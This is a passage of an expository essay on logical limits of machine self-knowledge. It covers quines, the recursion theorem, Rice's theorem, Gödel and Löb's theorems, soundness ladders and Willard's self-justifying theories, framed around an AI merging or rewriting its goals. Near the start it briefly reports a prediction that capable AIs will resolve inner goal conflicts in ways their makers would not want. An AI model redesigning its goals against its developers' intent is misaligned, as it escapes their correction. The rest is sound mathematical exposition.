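# The limits of machine self-knowledge

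## What it means for a machine to know itself

A computer program can take any text as data, including its own. Since the 1930s, logicians have worked out what programs and proof systems can establish about themselves. AI researchers later took up these results because an AI that rewrites itself, or works out what its goals are, has to reason about its own design.

One claim about such reasoning is that an AI can understand enough of its own design to merge its conflicting goals without being fully transparent to itself. Such conflicts could arise in ordinary training. Scott Alexander, in *Willpower, Human and Machine*, imagines an AI that first learns reflexes for a task and later develops a planning module on top of them, so that the two sometimes conflict. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes one way an agent could merge its values, by coming to represent earlier ones as special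 cases of simpler and broader ones. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that sufficiently capable AIs will notice their inner conflicts and resolve them, though probably not in a way their makers would like. It does not discuss how much self-knowledge this requires.

Self-reference seems to threaten the claim, because the machinery that examines the goals is part of what it examines. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts an AI in the real world with someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game, can in principle model all of it, and never has to think about the brain doing the modelling. The AI is part of the environment it reasons about, and its own parts can change or work against each other. Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931 seem to make the problem worse,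 because they show that no consistent system of proof with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. But a program can still have complete control of its own code, though people sometimes infer from the theorems that no AI could. A three-line program, for example, can overwrite its own file with zeros. What the theorems rule out depends on what one means by self-knowledge.

### Four things that pass for self-knowledge

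Someone who has their genome sequenced gets a very detailed description of themselves, the genetic instructions their body grew from, but they can't use it to predict whether they will take the stairs or the lift tomorrow.

Predicting one's own behaviour is a separate ability, and it is difficult in its own way because the prediction can influence the behaviour. For example, a commuter who predicts that she will miss her 8:10 train may leave early because of that prediction and catch the train.

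Self-verification is a system's proof, by its own standards, that its conclusions are correct. A bookkeeper attempts something similar when he checks his sums on the calculator that produced them. The check succeeds if the calculator is sound, but it may well succeed even if the calculator is faulty.

Self-trust requires much less. It means relying on one's own present or future conclusions without checking each one. A shopper who wrote "eggs" on a list at home buys eggs without driving back to look in the fridge. Nearly all ordinary thinking works this way, since a thinker who re-examined every earlier conclusion before using it would never reach a new one.

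An AI that merges its goals needs some self-model, meaning whatever it represents about its own design, beliefs or behaviour, because it has to recognise that it has two conflicting goals. It also has to predict, to some extent, what it would do after the merger. The main question is whether it needs self-verification too or can rely on self-trust.

### A program that contains its own text

Complete self-description seems impossible at first. The course notes *Recursion Theorem* present the puzzle as three statements that cannot all be true: living things are machines, living things reproduce themselves, and machines cannot reproduce themselves. The third looks plausible because a machine should be more complicated than anything it builds, and nothing is more complicated than itself. Similarly, a program that prints a fixed piece of text has to contain that text plus a command to print it,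 so it is always longer than its output. If a programmer pastes the whole program into the quoted text, the program grows and the quoted text no longer matches it.

The way out is to use one piece of text twice, once as an instruction and once as data. It works even in English:

> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

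Anyone who obeys this ends up with an exact copy of it. Here is the same trick in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name `s`. The template holds the text of both lines, with a gap, marked `%r`, where the template itself belongs. (Within it, `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` comes out as a single percent sign.) The second line fills the gap with the template, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is the two-line program, character for character. This avoids an infinite regress because the template contains only a gap for the program to fill, not a full copy of itself. Programmers call such programs quines.

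Printing is only one thing a program might do with its own text. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the trick is fully general: for anything one could program a computer to do with a program's text, there is a program that does exactly that with its own. In symbols, write p(a, b) for the result of running program p on inputs a and b. Kleene's recursion theorem states that for every program p there is a program q such that, for every input r,

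q(r) ≃ p(q, r).

The sign ≃ means that either both sides finish with the same answer or neither finishes. On the right, q appears as text that p can inspect.

To prove this, let fix(p, a) be the text of a program that has a built in as the first input of p and waits for the second. Producing that text is routine editing. Let d be the program that takes a text x and an input r and computes p(fix(x, x), r), and let q be fix(d, d). By the definition of fix, running q on r means running d on d and r. This gives p(fix(d, d), r) by the definition of d, which is p(q, r). The doubled d corresponds to the doubled sentence above. The online computability text *The Recursion Theorem* uses the same approach, starting from self-printing programs, and obtains q as the output of an auxiliary program that runs on its own text.

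A program can access its own code, so it can measure its length, count its branching instructions, or simulate itself. A later result extends this to groups of programs in which each has the text of all the others. Demski and Garrabrant use this kind of construction to write an agent and its universe as two programs that refer to each other. The limits on machine self-knowledge therefore do not come from a machine's lack of access to its own code.

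The theorem guarantees that a suitable q exists and gives a recipe for it, but an arbitrary program need not have access to its own text. A trained neural network, for example, does not normally receive its own parameters as input. Even a program that has its own text may not understand it, just as a person can have a file of their own genome without understanding it.

### What no program can decide about all programs

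The recursion theorem also shows that a complete self-description may be of little use for prediction. Let p be the program that takes a program text q and an input r, runs q on r, and adds one to the result. By the theorem, there is a q for which q(r) ≃ q(r) + 1. No number equals itself plus one, so q never produces an output. It has a perfect copy of its own code, but when it runs that copy to predict its output, the simulation starts another simulation, and so on without end.

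To say how far the trouble goes, we need to define what a program can do. A function is computable if some program calculates it. Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed an exact definition in the 1930s. These turned out to be equivalent, and nearly everyone now accepts that they capture the intuitive idea of a mechanical method. Two properties of collections are easy to confuse. A collection is *decidable* if a total procedure, a program that always halts with an answer, can determine whether any given candidate belongs to it. It is *listable* if a program can print its members one after another, perhaps forever. With only a list, we can confirm that something is in the collection once it appears, but until then we can't tell whether it ever will.

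The halting problem is to find a procedure that always determines correctly, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. No such procedure exists. Suppose H were one. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that applies H to its own text and input, then runs forever if H answers "halts" and stops if H answers "runs forever". Either answer is wrong. Logicians call this a diagonal construction, a way of building a sentence or program that refers to itself and does the opposite of what anyone proves or predicts about it. A computer can still list the programs that halt by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and printing the name of each one that stops.

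Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem concerns what a program does, such as whether it ever outputs a zero, rather than features of its text, such as whether it contains an if-then instruction, which anyone can check by reading. Rice proved that no total procedure decides any behavioural property, unless the property is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do. This follows from the same diagonal construction. Suppose a procedure D decides a property that one program has and another lacks. Some program applies D to its own text, then imitates the program *without* the property if D answers yes and the program *with* it if D answers no, so D's answer about that program is wrong.

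Whether a redesigned AI will ever act against its old goal is a question about behaviour, so no general test can answer it for every possible redesign. Both theorems rule out a single procedure that handles all programs correctly, but neither shows that any particular program is impossible to analyse, and people routinely work out whether particular programs halt. A checker can also err in just one direction, for instance by approving only programs it can show to be safe and rejecting some safe ones along with the unsafe ones. An AI choosing among redesigns can limit itself to those it can analyse, though this means passing over some that would have been better.

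(Strictly, a real computer has finite memory, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and a bigger machine could in principle watch for the repetition. A mere thousand bits of memory allow about 10³⁰¹ states, so this is not much help.)

### When the incompleteness theorems apply

Gödel's results are about proof, so they require a few more definitions. A formal theory is a set of axioms and inference rules whose theorems a computer could list one by one. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The standard example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for zero, "the next number", addition, multiplication, and reasoning by induction. It has infinitely many axioms, but a computer can check whether a given formula is one of them, and so can check any proof. Finding a proof is harder, because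 the search may never end. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, an inconsistent theory proves every statement, which makes it useless.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the theorems hold for any consistent theory that contains a certain amount of arithmetic and whose theorems a program can list. Such a theory can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements, and it cannot prove its own consistency. All the conditions are necessary. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so it leaves none undecided. Taking every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom gives a consistent and complete theory, but no program could list its theorems. The theorems also don't apply to some theories that contain too little arithmetic. For example, the theory of whole numbers with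 addition but no multiplication is complete, and a program can decide whether any given statement is provable in it. Alfred Tarski showed the same for Euclidean geometry and, more surprisingly, for the arithmetic of the real numbers with both addition and multiplication.

The theorems require only modest arithmetic. Seven axioms about addition, multiplication and the next number are enough for the first theorem, without any induction, while the usual proofs of the second need somewhat more. The theorems also apply to set theory, which is not about numbers, because arithmetic can be translated into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns against reading the theorems as proof that some truths are absolutely unprovable. Any statement that one theory leaves open can be proved in another, if only one that adds the statement as an axiom, but the enlarged theory then leaves other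 statements open.

An AI that believed only what it could derive from fixed axioms would meet these conditions. People and language models don't, because they guess, contradict themselves and revise their answers, so there is no consistent, listable body of theorems for Gödel's argument to apply to. A system that revises its guesses can even do things that no formal theory can. For example, a program could start by guessing that each other program will never halt, and change that guess if it later sees the program stop. It would revise each guess at most once and end up right about every program. But at any time some of its "never halts" guesses may be wrong, and it has no general way to tell which.

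A system outside the reach of the incompleteness theorems is thus not necessarily reliable. If it confidently asserts its own consistency but is often mistaken, it has not verified anything. The halting problem and Rice's theorem still apply to it, as they do to any program. Gödel's theorems apply again as soon as the system relies on proof for part of its work, for example by accepting a rewrite of itself only when it can prove, in some fixed theory, that the rewrite is safe.

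## Arithmetic asked to vouch for its own proofs

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the simplest case in which to see what a theory can prove about its own proofs. Its language covers only numbers, but Gödel assigned a number to each sentence and proof, so PA can prove things about them by proving things about their numbers.

One way to do this is to assign a number to each symbol and code a string of symbols as a product of successive primes, with those numbers as exponents. If "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2, then "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a number in the same way. Other codings work equally well, as long as a program can translate in both directions.

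Claims about proofs then turn into claims about numbers. A program can check whether the number p codes a correct proof of formula number n. For any relation that a program can decide, there is a formula of arithmetic for which PA proves every true case and refutes every false one. The sentence "φ is provable in PA" therefore becomes "there is a number p that codes a proof of φ", which is an ordinary but very long statement about addition and multiplication. Logicians abbreviate it as □φ and call □ the provability predicate.

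### Three conditions on provability

The main proofs below use just three facts about □, known as the Löb conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives them as follows, for all sentences φ and ψ:

1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
2. PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ.

The first condition holds because checking a proof is a finite calculation, and PA can reproduce any finite calculation. The second holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding one step gives a proof of ψ. The third is the first condition proved inside PA. None of them lets one infer φ from □φ.

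A predicate can pick out exactly the provable sentences and still fail these conditions. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a variant that counts a proof of φ only if no proof of "not φ" has a smaller code number. If PA is consistent, the same sentences count as provable under this definition. But PA can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense, because it can prove 0 ≠ 1 and check that no proof of 0 = 1 has a smaller code number, and the definition excludes any proof with a larger one. This is no evidence that PA is consistent, since the definition would exclude a proof of 0 = 1 even if one existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Gödel's theorems explains that the second theorem depends on how provability is expressed, and not only on which sentences are provable.

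### Gödel's two theorems

Gödel's proofs also need a sentence that refers to itself. The diagonal lemma supplies one. For any formula A(x), there is a sentence D such that PA proves that D is equivalent to A(the code of D).

The construction resembles the one behind the recursion theorem. Let sub(n, m) be the code of the formula we get by replacing the variable in the formula with code n with the number m. Let k be the code of the formula A(sub(x, x)), and let D be A(sub(k, k)). Replacing x with k in A(sub(x, x)) gives D, so sub(k, k) is the code of D. The repeated k corresponds to the repeated d in fix(d, d).

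Taking "x is not provable" for A(x) gives a sentence G for which PA proves

G ↔ ¬□G.

People often paraphrase G as "I am not provable". This is useful, but the lemma guarantees only that G and the statement "G is not provable" have the same truth value, not that they mean the same thing.

If PA proves G, it also proves □G by the first condition and ¬□G by the equivalence, so it is inconsistent. If PA instead proves ¬G, it also proves □G, the claim that some number codes a proof of G. But if PA is consistent, no number does, and PA can prove this for any particular number. PA would then be proving a false claim of existence, though not an outright contradiction. So if PA is consistent and proves no false claims of this kind, it neither proves nor refutes G, which is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem for PA. G is then true, since it amounts to "no number codes a proof of G". Rosser found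 a different sentence for which consistency alone is enough.

The second theorem is that PA, if consistent, cannot prove the consistency statement, ¬□(0 = 1). Gödel's idea was to formalise the first half of the argument above inside PA, which gives a proof of "if PA is consistent, then G". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, and we have just seen that it can't. Some theories do prove their own consistency, but they lack something that PA has.

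It follows that if PA is consistent, there is no sentence it can prove to be unprovable. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so "φ has no proof" implies that PA is consistent.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite of Gödel's sentence, a sentence H for which PA proves H ↔ □H. It seemed that H could be either true and provable or false and unprovable without contradiction. *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) showed that H is provable. Löb first proved this for H alone, and he credits the more general theorem to a suggestion by the paper's referee, who turned out to be Henkin.

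Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

For the proof, use the diagonal lemma to get a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". PA then proves each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the choice of L.
2. L → (□L → φ), which is half of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 2 by the first condition.
4. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 3 by the second condition.
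5. □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ), by the second condition.
6. □L → (□□L → □φ), from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → □□L, by the third condition.
8. □L → □φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. □φ → φ, by assumption.
10. □L → φ, from lines 8 and 9.
11. L, from line 10 and the other half of line 1.
12. □L, from line 11 by the first condition.
13. φ, from lines 10 and 12.

The first eight lines hold for any φ, even a false one. They show only that a proof of L would give a proof of φ. We use the assumption in line 9 to get from a proof of φ to φ itself.

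Löb points out that the same reasoning produces a paradox in ordinary language. It arises from the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A is any claim. If the sentence is true, then A is true. But that is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true, and therefore A is true. PA avoids the paradox because L is about provability instead of truth, and PA can't in general infer L from □L.

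Henkin's question now has a quick answer. PA proves □H → H, so it proves H.

The second incompleteness theorem follows by taking 0 = 1 for φ. Since PA refutes 0 = 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), which states that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved that sentence, it would also prove 0 = 1.

### What a reasoner can conclude from a proof

A reasoner that believes exactly the theorems of PA can accept any particular proof it is shown. For every number p and sentence φ, PA proves "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ". If p codes such a proof, then φ is a theorem, and so is the conditional. If p doesn't, PA proves that it doesn't, and the conditional follows.

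The reasoner can't prove "if there is a proof of φ, then φ" for every φ. These sentences, written □φ → φ, make up the soundness schema. Löb's theorem shows that PA proves □φ → φ exactly when it already proves φ, so the reasoner can vouch for proofs of φ only when it can prove φ without that assurance.

Suppose a colleague reports that PA proves φ but doesn't send the proof. Someone who trusts PA and the colleague would accept φ at once. The reasoner can't derive φ from the report alone, but it can search for a proof and will eventually find one if the report is true. The difficulty is more serious when the search would take too long, or when the proofs don't exist yet, as when an agent must decide whether to build a successor that will act on whatever it proves.

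PA can still prove a good deal about what it can prove. Some of these results are general laws, written with □, "not", "and", "or", "if-then" and letters that stand for arbitrary sentences. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that a short list of principles yields all the laws of this form that PA can prove. The list contains little more than the second Löb condition and Löb's theorem in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program can decide whether a given law follows from this list, even though no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic PA proves. One of these laws is the second incompleteness theorem, so PA proves that if it is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

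### A proof for every number but no proof for all

The soundness schema is also the difference between proving each case of a statement and proving all of them at once. Take the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, it proves this for each particular n by checking. PA can even prove that, for every n, this statement has a proof in PA. Either n codes no proof of 0 = 1, which a check will confirm, or it does, and then PA proves everything. But "no n codes a proof of 0 = 1" is the consistency statement, which PA can't prove.

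Reuben Goodstein found an example in 1944 that has nothing to do with proofs on its face. Start with any number and write it as a sum of powers of 2, writing the exponents, and any exponents of exponents, in the same way. Now replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3, replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1 again, and so on. From 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4, it starts like this:

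| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers keep growing for a very long time. According to Kirby and Paris (1982), in *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic*, the sequence starting from 4 first reaches zero at step 3 × 2^402653211 − 3, which has more than 121 million digits.

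Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches zero. The last column of the table shows why. Its entries are ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after all the finite numbers, then ω + 1, and much later ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, while subtracting 1 always lowers it. A sequence of ordinals can't go down forever, so the process has to stop, and it can only stop at zero.

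This argument uses ordinals as far as ε₀, the first ordinal beyond all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. PA can prove that descending sequences below any one of these towers end, but not that all descending sequences below ε₀ do. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1936 that this principle would prove the consistency of PA, so by the second theorem PA can't prove it. Kirby and Paris showed that PA can't prove Goodstein's theorem either, using unintended models of PA, which contain infinitely large "numbers". *Goodstein revisited* (2014) gets the same result more directly. It shows inside PA that if every Goodstein sequence ends, so does every descending sequence below ε₀ that a simple type of program can generate. PA can't prove that all of those descending sequences end, so it can't prove Goodstein's theorem.

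For any particular starting number, PA does prove that the sequence reaches zero. Writing out the whole calculation for 4 is hopeless, but there are much shorter proofs that use a sufficiently high tower of ω's. The height needed depends on the starting number. Kirby and Paris show that if we allow induction only for formulas up to some fixed complexity, the resulting theory can handle starting numbers up to towers of a certain height in general, but not those one level higher. There is a uniform recipe for turning a starting number into a proof, and PA can verify that the recipe works. So PA proves

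for every n, □(the sequence from n reaches zero),

but it does not prove

for every n, the sequence from n reaches zero.

Getting from the first statement to the second requires trusting only that whenever PA proves that some number passes a mechanical check, such a number exists. Logicians call this property 1-consistency. Goodstein's theorem has a more general version, in which the base can grow according to other simple computable rules. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) states that, given the axioms of PA, this version is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA. Someone who trusts PA this far can therefore accept Goodstein's theorem without following the argument about ordinals.

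### Which truths arithmetic can define and list

Alfred Tarski's theorem rules out replacing the infinite schema for soundness with the simpler single sentence "every provable sentence is true". If PA is consistent, no formula True(x) in the language of arithmetic lets PA prove True(the code of φ) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. If one did, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence equivalent to its own untruth, and PA would prove a contradiction. A similar argument shows that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences, whatever PA can prove about it.

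Gödel noticed that arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences before he arrived at his incompleteness theorems. This fact gives a short proof of a weaker version of the first theorem. Arithmetic can define which of its sentences are provable, so the provable sentences can't be exactly the true ones. If everything provable is true, then some true sentences are unprovable.

The restriction disappears if we limit the complexity of the sentences. Logicians sort sentences of arithmetic by how "for some number" and "for every number" alternate in front of a condition that a program can check. A Σ₁ sentence has the form "some number passes this check", and a Π₁ sentence has the form "every number passes this check". At the next level, Σ₂ sentences start with "for some x, every y" and Π₂ sentences with "for every x, some y", and so on. For each n, a Σₙ formula defines truth for Σₙ sentences,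 but no single formula defines truth for all levels.

With these partial definitions, PA can prove that any finite collection of its axioms is consistent. It defines truth for sentences as complex as those axioms, shows that the axioms are true, and concludes that they don't lead to a contradiction. PA still can't prove that all its axioms together are consistent, even though any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them. As with Goodstein's theorem, PA proves each case separately but can't prove that all of them hold.

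Definitions are one thing and lists are another. Cantone, Omodeo and Savino (2026), in *Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary*, consider any knowledge base that a program can list and that contains only truths. They don't assume that it works by proof, or that it contains the logical consequences of what is in it. They ask for which classes of sentences it could contain every truth:

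| Class | Example | Can a listable, truthful knowledge base contain every truth in the class? |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | This program halts | Yes |
| Π₁ | This program never halts | No |
| Σ₂ | This program prints only finitely many lines | No |
| Π₂ | Every Goodstein sequence reaches zero | No |

The answer is also no for every higher class. Such a knowledge base exists for Σ₁ because each true Σ₁ sentence has a finite certificate, so a program can find them all by searching, and PA already proves them all. For Π₁, suppose K is such a knowledge base, and take a sentence G equivalent to "G is not in K". If G were in K, it would be false, but K contains only truths. So G is not in K, which makes G a true Π₁ sentence that K lacks. For Σ₂ and above, the true sentences are too complex for any program to list. Cantone and colleagues don't present this as stronger than the classical results, and they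 note that the Π₁ case is equivalent to Gödel's first theorem. Their version is useful because it applies however a system acquired its knowledge.

Many safety claims are Π₁, for example that a program will never send a certain command. Any listable, truthful knowledge base lacks some true Π₁ claims.

### The ladder of soundness schemas

If PA can't prove its own soundness schema, we can add the schema as new axioms. The resulting theory, T₁, proves that PA is consistent, because one of the new axioms is □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. It also proves sentences that PA cannot, and if PA is sound, so is T₁.

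But T₁ can't prove its own consistency. A program can still list its theorems, and it contains enough arithmetic, so the second theorem applies to it. The new axioms only cover proofs in PA, and a proof in T₁ may use the new axioms too. We can add a soundness schema for T₁ to get T₂, then one for T₂ to get T₃, and so on. Each new theory can prove the consistency of the one before it, but still can't prove its own.

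A theory S that has the axioms of PA plus the sentence "if S proves φ, then φ" for every φ would avoid the ladder, but it is inconsistent. Its definition is circular, though self-reference of the kind in the recursion theorem makes it legitimate. Löb's theorem also applies to S. Since S proves "if S proves φ, then φ" for every φ, it proves every φ, including 0 = 1.

A reasoner thus moves from PA to T₁ without a proof in PA that the move is safe. The move may still be reasonable. Anyone who uses PA because they think its theorems are true already accepts what the new axioms state, and adopting them just makes this explicit. In the terms of the previous section, this is self-trust rather than self-verification.

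Alan Turing, who introduced the ladder in 1939, continued it past the finite rungs and through the ordinals. After T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on comes T_ω, which combines them all, then T_ω plus its own soundness schema, and so on. Stating what "provable on the rungs below" means requires a program that describes the ordering of the rungs, and different programs for the same ordering can produce theories with different theorems.

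Turing used this to show that for every true Π₁ sentence, some description of a ladder of length ω + 1 leads to a proof of it. This does not get round Gödel's theorem. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) explain in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that the result relies on peculiar definitions of the axioms. We can recognise that such a definition describes the natural ladder only if we already know that the sentence is true.

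Turing conjectured that ladders of this kind could reach every truth of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962, but showed that it becomes true with a stronger schema, "for every x, if φ(x) is provable, then φ(x)". This schema supplies the step missing from the Goodstein example, so a single rung of the stronger ladder is enough to prove Goodstein's theorem. Pakhomov and colleagues showed that for true sentences of class Π₂ₙ₊₁, a stronger ladder of length ωⁿ + 1 is always enough, but one of length ωⁿ sometimes isn't.

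Feferman proved that there are single paths up the ladder along which the stronger schema eventually yields every arithmetical truth. This doesn't give a machine a way to discover all those truths, because the machine would have to choose the right description of the ladder. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths of arithmetic.

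## Systems that verify more about themselves by giving something up

A theory that can't prove its own consistency, because of the second incompleteness theorem, may still prove something weaker about itself, and a theory that gives up some of its arithmetic can even prove its own consistency. Logicians have worked out several of these trade-offs, in some cases almost exactly.

### Finite parts and short proofs

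PA's partial definitions of truth let it prove that any finite collection of its axioms is consistent. This result, which logicians credit to Andrzej Mostowski, implies that no finite list of axioms has the same theorems as PA. If one did, PA would prove the list consistent, so the list would prove its own consistency.

This exchange isn't available to a theory with finitely many axioms, because such a theory is one of its own finite parts. The exchange is valuable for PA because every proof uses only finitely many axioms. But each finite set of axioms needs its own consistency proof. Let PAₙ be PA with induction only for Σₙ formulas. PA proves "for every n, PA proves that PAₙ is consistent", but not "for every n, PAₙ is consistent", which amounts to the consistency of PA.

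Another option is to limit the length of the proofs. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of 0 = 1 in a theory T has n symbols or fewer. A computer could confirm it by checking every string of up to n symbols, but the number of strings grows exponentially with n, and so would a proof that recorded the search. In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether T has much shorter proofs of Con(n). Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that for many theories, including PA and the standard set theory ZF, the length of the shortest proof is at most a polynomial in n. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák 2016) explains that the method again relies on partial definitions of truth. A short proof contains only formulas of limited complexity, so a definition of truth for formulas of that complexity is enough. The hard part is keeping the definition, and the proofs about it, short.

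Friedman had already found a lower limit on the length of bounded consistency proofs by adapting Gödel's argument. He used a sentence D, "This sentence has no proof in T of n symbols or fewer". If T had such a proof, T could also check it and so refute D, which would make T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, D is true and every proof of it has more than n symbols. D has a short derivation from a bounded consistency statement, so proofs of bounded consistency can't be very short either. Pudlák later brought the upper and lower limits close together for many theories with finitely many axioms, using a proof system in which one can name an object after proving that it exists. In that system, the shortest proof of Con(n) is nearly as long as the longest proofs it covers, with at most about n symbols and at least about n/(log n)², ignoring constant factors.

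A theory that proves the full consistency of T can prove each Con(n) by substituting n into the general statement. To rule out contradictions of up to a trillion symbols, it needs little more than the few hundred symbols it takes to write that number down. T itself needs an enormous proof. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), a program can construct T's proofs in polynomial time, and a very weak theory can prove that the program works for every n.

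None of this would reassure someone who doubts T. Pudlák remarks that a consistency proof in a theory we don't already believe would be useless. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers a sceptic, Ulphia, who thinks only bounded claims of this kind are meaningful. She would want a proof in some weaker system she accepts. Pudlák and others conjecture that the length of such proofs grows faster than any polynomial in the bound. If so, any proof she could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. The conjecture is probably very hard to settle, because a proof of it would show that P ≠ NP.

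### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

The computer scientist Dan Willard kept the full consistency statement and weakened the arithmetic instead. The simplest way to get a theory to prove its own consistency is to add the axiom "no proof from these axioms, including this one, ends in 0 = 1". Adding this axiom to PA makes it inconsistent, by the second theorem. Willard (2013), in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, calls a theory self-justifying if it proves its own consistency and is in fact consistent. He looked for theories weak enough to stay consistent when this axiom is added.

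The main examples have addition, subtraction, division and a few other operations, but not multiplication. They can still express "x times y is z" by using division, and they can prove, for example, that x times y is z exactly when y times x is z. But they can neither prove nor disprove that such a z exists for every x and y. Such a theory can include every Π₁ theorem of PA, translated into this vocabulary. So if PA can prove that a program will never send a certain command, the weaker theory can prove it too.

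Multiplication matters because joining two texts roughly multiplies their code numbers. In decimal notation, writing 456 after 123 gives 123456, which is 123 × 1000 + 456. A theory that can't prove that products always exist can't prove that two texts can always be joined. Gödel's argument depends on building longer texts from shorter ones. The second Löb condition joins two proofs, and the third turns a proof of φ into a longer proof that φ is provable. Willard's theories can't show in general that these longer texts exist. They can still contain self-referential sentences, such as the consistency axiom, but they can't carry out the reasoning that would derive a contradiction from them.

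Willard explains the difference with two sequences that start at 2. Doubling a hundred times gives a number with 102 binary digits, while squaring a hundred times gives one with more than 10³⁰. With multiplication, a short proof can therefore show that there are numbers long enough to encode the proof itself and a great deal of reasoning about it. With addition alone, a proof can reach only numbers that are no longer than the proof.

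This also suggests why the new axiom doesn't make the theory inconsistent. Suppose some proof from these axioms ended in a contradiction, and take the one with the smallest code, p. Roughly speaking, this proof can only establish the existence of numbers smaller than p. None of those numbers codes a proof of a contradiction, because p is the smallest that does. So the consistency axiom is true of every number the proof can use, and the other axioms are true of all numbers. A contradiction can't follow from axioms that are true of all the numbers used in the proof, so no such proof exists. Willard's full proof is much more complicated, and it shows that the theory is consistent whenever the axioms of the original theory, such as PA, are true.

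Willard also has to restrict the rules of proof. Ordinary proofs use modus ponens, the rule that takes us from φ and φ → ψ to ψ, so they can build on lemmas. This is enough to bring back the fast growth. Consider the lemma "for every v, the number 2^(2^i) · v exists". Applying it twice gives the same lemma for i + 1, so after n such steps we have a number with about 2ⁿ digits, although we only ever started from addition. Willard therefore uses semantic tableaux, a method that proves a sentence by showing that every attempt to make it false fails, and that doesn't use modus ponens. He can allow Σ₁ and Π₁ lemmas, but the lemma about v is Π₂. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, describes how little room is left between what is possible and what isn't. The results from both papers look like this:

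| What the theory assumes always exists | Proofs that the consistency statement covers | Can the theory prove its own consistency? |
|---|---|---|
| Not even n + 1 | Ordinary proofs | Some can |
| n + 1 | Ordinary proofs | No natural theory can |
| Sums | Tableau proofs with Σ₁ and Π₁ lemmas | Some can |
| Sums | Tableau proofs with Σ₂ and Π₂ lemmas | No |
| Sums and products | Tableau proofs | Most can't |

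Willard argues that engineers would hardly miss what his theories lack. The theories can prove that multiplication with rounding, as in computers' floating-point arithmetic, always gives a result. They can also produce the left and right halves of an exact product as two separate numbers.

A more serious reservation is that these theories prove their consistency in one line, from an axiom that asserts it. This meets the definition of self-verification, but it is more like self-trust, and Willard compares it to an instinctive faith that falls short of a full proof. Our reason for believing the axiom is his argument, made from outside the theory. The axiom also doesn't give the theory its own soundness schema. According to Willard, essentially no theory weaker than PA can prove "if this theory proves φ, then φ" for every Π₁ sentence φ. A reasoner of this kind can rule out a contradiction among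 its future proofs, but it can't always accept a Π₁ sentence just because it has learned that a proof exists.

### Consistency one proof at a time

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues in *Provability of Consistency* (2026) that PA can prove its own consistency without giving anything up, if we state consistency correctly. David Hilbert, who made consistency proofs a central goal of logic in the 1920s, wanted to know that no finite sequence of formulas is a derivation of a contradiction. When sequences are coded as numbers, this becomes a series of separate statements: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not code one, and so on.

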